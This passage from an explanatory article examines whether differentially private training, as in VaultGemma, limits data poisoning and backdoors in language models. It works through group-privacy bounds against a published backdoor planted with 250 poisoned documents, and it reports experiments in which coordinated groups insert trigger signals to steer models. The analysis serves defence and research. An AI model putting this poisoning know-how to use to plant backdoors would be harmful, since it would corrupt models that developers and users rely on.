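The bound may therefore fail to limit the influence of even one short document if the developers sampled it seven times, although they sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents containing about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill about 410 sequences. Scattered among other documents, they would be spread across even more sequences, because a document of 1,680 tokens spans at least two. The group ε is then at least 820, which is so large that the bound places no meaningful limit on the documents' combined influence.

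The δ term alone exceeds 1 at 13 sequences. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) shows that general formulas of this kind are loose for private gradient descent and gives a method to calculate the exact limit for a group. But at a fixed δ, the exact ε for a group of k units is still at least k times the ε for a single unit, so for 410 sequences it would again be at least 820.

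The published figures do understate how well VaultGemma limits the shift from a single sequence. If q is the probability that a sequence enters a given batch and T is the number of steps, Pinsker's inequality limits the shift to about

√(T q² (e^(1/σ²) − 1) / 2)

With T = 100,000, q = 0.00004 and σ = 0.614, this bound is about 0.03 on any prompt, far below the 0.76 that follows from ε = 2. The combined shift from several sequences is at most the sum of their individual shifts, so the bound is still informative for up to about 30 sequences, or 31,000 tokens, but for 410 sequences it is also uninformative.

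The worst case assumes that all 410 sequences produce gradients in the same direction, at the maximum permitted size, every time they appear. Their combined effect over the whole run would then be more than eight times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise in that direction. Real documents produce smaller gradients once the model has learned them, and those gradients do not all point the same way, so an uninformative bound does not show that 250 documents could control VaultGemma.

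Some evidence suggests that private training reduces the effect of repeated text even where its guarantee no longer gives a useful bound. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. The test measured memorisation, not backdoors, but the result suggests that the effect of private training weakens gradually as text is repeated more often.

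### Making the contributor the unit

To limit a contributor's influence directly, the developer has to treat all of that contributor's data as one unit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* gives the example of a banking assistant whose customers each have many conversations. Protecting each conversation separately might not stop a model from learning an account number that appears in several of them.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to extend differential privacy from single documents to contributors. The first keeps at most k documents from each contributor, trains with document-level privacy, and applies the group privacy bound for k documents. If each contributor may supply ten documents and the developer wants a contributor-level ε of 1, the document-level ε has to be about 0.1. The second samples contributors instead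 of documents, averages the gradients of each contributor's documents, and clips that average before adding noise. The clipping gives a company that sends 10,000 documents the same maximum influence on each training step as a person who sends one.

Both methods require the developer to know which person supplied which data. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that perfect and stable identifiers for every person behind a text essentially never exist. An email thread has several authors, and one person can have several accounts. Someone with ten accounts has ten times the intended ε. In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that protecting whole users would be better where data clearly belong to particular users. The developers chose to protect sequences because their training data came from a mixture of sources.

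Private training also needs enough contributors to make the noise small compared with what their data have in common. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that privately fine-tuning a language model typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. A company can often find that many users, but a group of hospitals that wants to protect each hospital's records as a whole probably cannot find enough hospitals.

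Differential privacy limits the influence of useful contributors as much as that of harmful ones. In the earlier example, a local historian's website raised the probability of the correct year for a village bridge from 2% to 97%. With a contributor-level ε of 1 and a negligible δ, the probability could rise to at most 5.4%. If ten people had independently written about the bridge, their group ε would be 10, which would allow the model to learn the year but not guarantee that it did.

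### The cost in accuracy and computation

VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The table compares its scores with those of a newer non-private model of the same size and of GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
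| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training lowers performance, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. The relative gap is largest in general knowledge, as one would expect if private training mainly prevents a model from learning facts that few texts mention.

VaultGemma also needed far more computation than is usual for a model of its size. Its batches contained about 53 trillion tokens in total, counting repeats, or about 53,000 per parameter, whereas half of Souly and colleagues' models trained on about 20 per parameter. Sinha and McKenna advise developers who want privacy to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they otherwise would.

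Fine-tuning is easier to make private, but private fine-tuning has a similar problem with new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI products and models newer than GPT-J's training data. The researchers then asked the model to write articles on these subjects and used another model to check each claim against the original article.

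| Model | Supported claims, AI subjects | Supported claims, science subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

With ε = 8, the model learned nothing measurable about the AI subjects from fine-tuning. The differences are small, and the difference on these subjects between ε = 16 and no privacy was not significant when Ramesh and colleagues averaged the results by subject. Human annotators found a larger gap in a sample of the better articles, where the original text supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model with ε = 16.

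When the private models had failed to learn something, they spread probability over more possible next words and wrote false statements rather than leaving it out. On the science subjects, they often had lower perplexity than the non-private model even though fewer of their claims were correct, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy. In another experiment, which varied how often a fact appeared, a privately trained model had to see a fact several times to learn it. With stricter privacy settings, it did not learn the facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

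### Why lying hardly pays

*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) points out that differential privacy also weakens the incentive to lie. A person whose report hardly changes the result cannot gain much by lying. This holds for any preferences, including those of a contributor who cares about only one input.

The proof uses another form of the definition. Let u give the contributor's utility from each possible trained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. As *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) explains, when δ is 0 the limit on probabilities also limits the expected value of every non-negative function. The reason is that one can build up such an expected value by adding together the probabilities that u exceeds each possible level. Therefore

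expected utility after lying ≤ e^ε × expected utility after honesty

and, since utility is at most 1,

gain from lying ≤ (e^ε − 1) × expected utility after honesty ≤ e^ε − 1

With ε = 0.1, the gain is at most about 0.105. The same limit holds if a contributor defines u as the probability that the model recommends the contributor's hotel in response to one particular prompt. The earlier bound for the idealised learner, 2Bα/(1 − α), gives no useful limit on such a contributor's gain.

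With ε = 2, the general limit is 6.4, which rules nothing out because no gain can exceed 1. The limit on the shift is tighter but still allows a gain of 0.76. The version that includes the honest utility is more useful when a contributor would get very little by being honest, as is usually the case with a rare trigger and a dangerous command. For example, if honest data would lead to the desired answer 1% of the time, lying could add at most 6.4 percentage points.

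These bounds hold only if the unit includes everything the contributor might falsify. They also depend on which changes to the training set ε covers. A lie replaces honest data with false data, but many published values of ε, like VaultGemma's, cover only removing or blanking a unit. Replacing a unit then counts as two changes, so ε doubles. The ε values of contributors who lie together also add up. If ten of them coordinate and each has an ε of 0.1, their group ε is 1, and the sharper formula's limit on gain rises from 0.05 for one contributor to 0.46 for the group.

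The argument for expecting honesty has a weakness, because differential privacy limits what a contributor can lose by lying as well as what they can gain. If someone else pays a contributor to insert false claims, or if checking facts takes effort, the effect on the model's answers gives the contributor little reason to refuse the payment or check the facts. Contributors who want to improve the model also gain little by sending better data.

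### Organised groups under private training

The guarantee for groups quickly becomes too weak to be useful as the group grows, so experiments are needed to show whether private training limits larger groups' influence in practice. Solanki and colleagues tested this with the strategy from Hardt and colleagues' resume experiment. Group members add a signal to their data and change the label to the one they want. The data sets were handwritten digits, small photographs, bank marketing records and resumes. For the digits, the signal was a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner, and the target label was 8. For each data set, they varied the group's share of the data, the clipping threshold and ε, which ranged from 1 to 15.

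The share needed for success rose as ε fell. This held for different clipping thresholds and when the training method adjusted the threshold automatically. But stronger privacy usually also reduced accuracy. The table shows accuracy at the middle of the three clipping thresholds. For resumes, accuracy is the proportion of individual skill labels the model got right.

| Data | Without privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
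|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Small photographs | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Resumes | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank records | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't use differential privacy to prevent a group from having significant influence without making its model uncompetitive. The results on the photographs support this most clearly, but on the bank records privacy barely reduced the model's performance.

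They also prove a theorem about a group that tries to move the model's parameters to a chosen target. Like Hardt and colleagues' result for neural networks, it assumes that the group can respond to the model at every step. After enough training, the remaining distance to the target is, with high probability, at most roughly

σC√d / (bαξ)

where d is the number of parameters, b is the batch size, α is the group's share, and ξ measures how strongly the clipped gradients pull towards the target. More noise increases this distance, and a larger group reduces it. But the theorem guarantees a minimum level of success for the group. A weaker guarantee does not prove that the group will do worse, so the evidence that private training limits groups comes from the experiments. The definition itself gives no useful limit here: 500 members, or 1% of the digit data, have a group ε of 500 even when each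 has an ε of 1.

Private training weakens a group whatever its aims. Gig workers seeking fair treatment from a platform need more members to succeed, just as fraudsters do. Solanki and colleagues warn that a platform could use privacy as a pretext for resisting its users, although they found no specific evidence that any has. They also cite earlier findings that private training can reduce accuracy more for underrepresented groups. The noise is the same size for everyone, so it more easily hides a pattern that few people share than one that many do.

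Making the contributor the unit of privacy partly answers this objection, because influence then depends on how many people take part, not on how much each writes. The model can learn about a problem that ten thousand residents each describe, but not about one described only in ten thousand documents from a single company. Fifty speakers of a small language may still have too little combined influence to stand out from the noise. A larger ε would allow them more influence, but it would also make it easier to find out who took part, and they may want some privacy.
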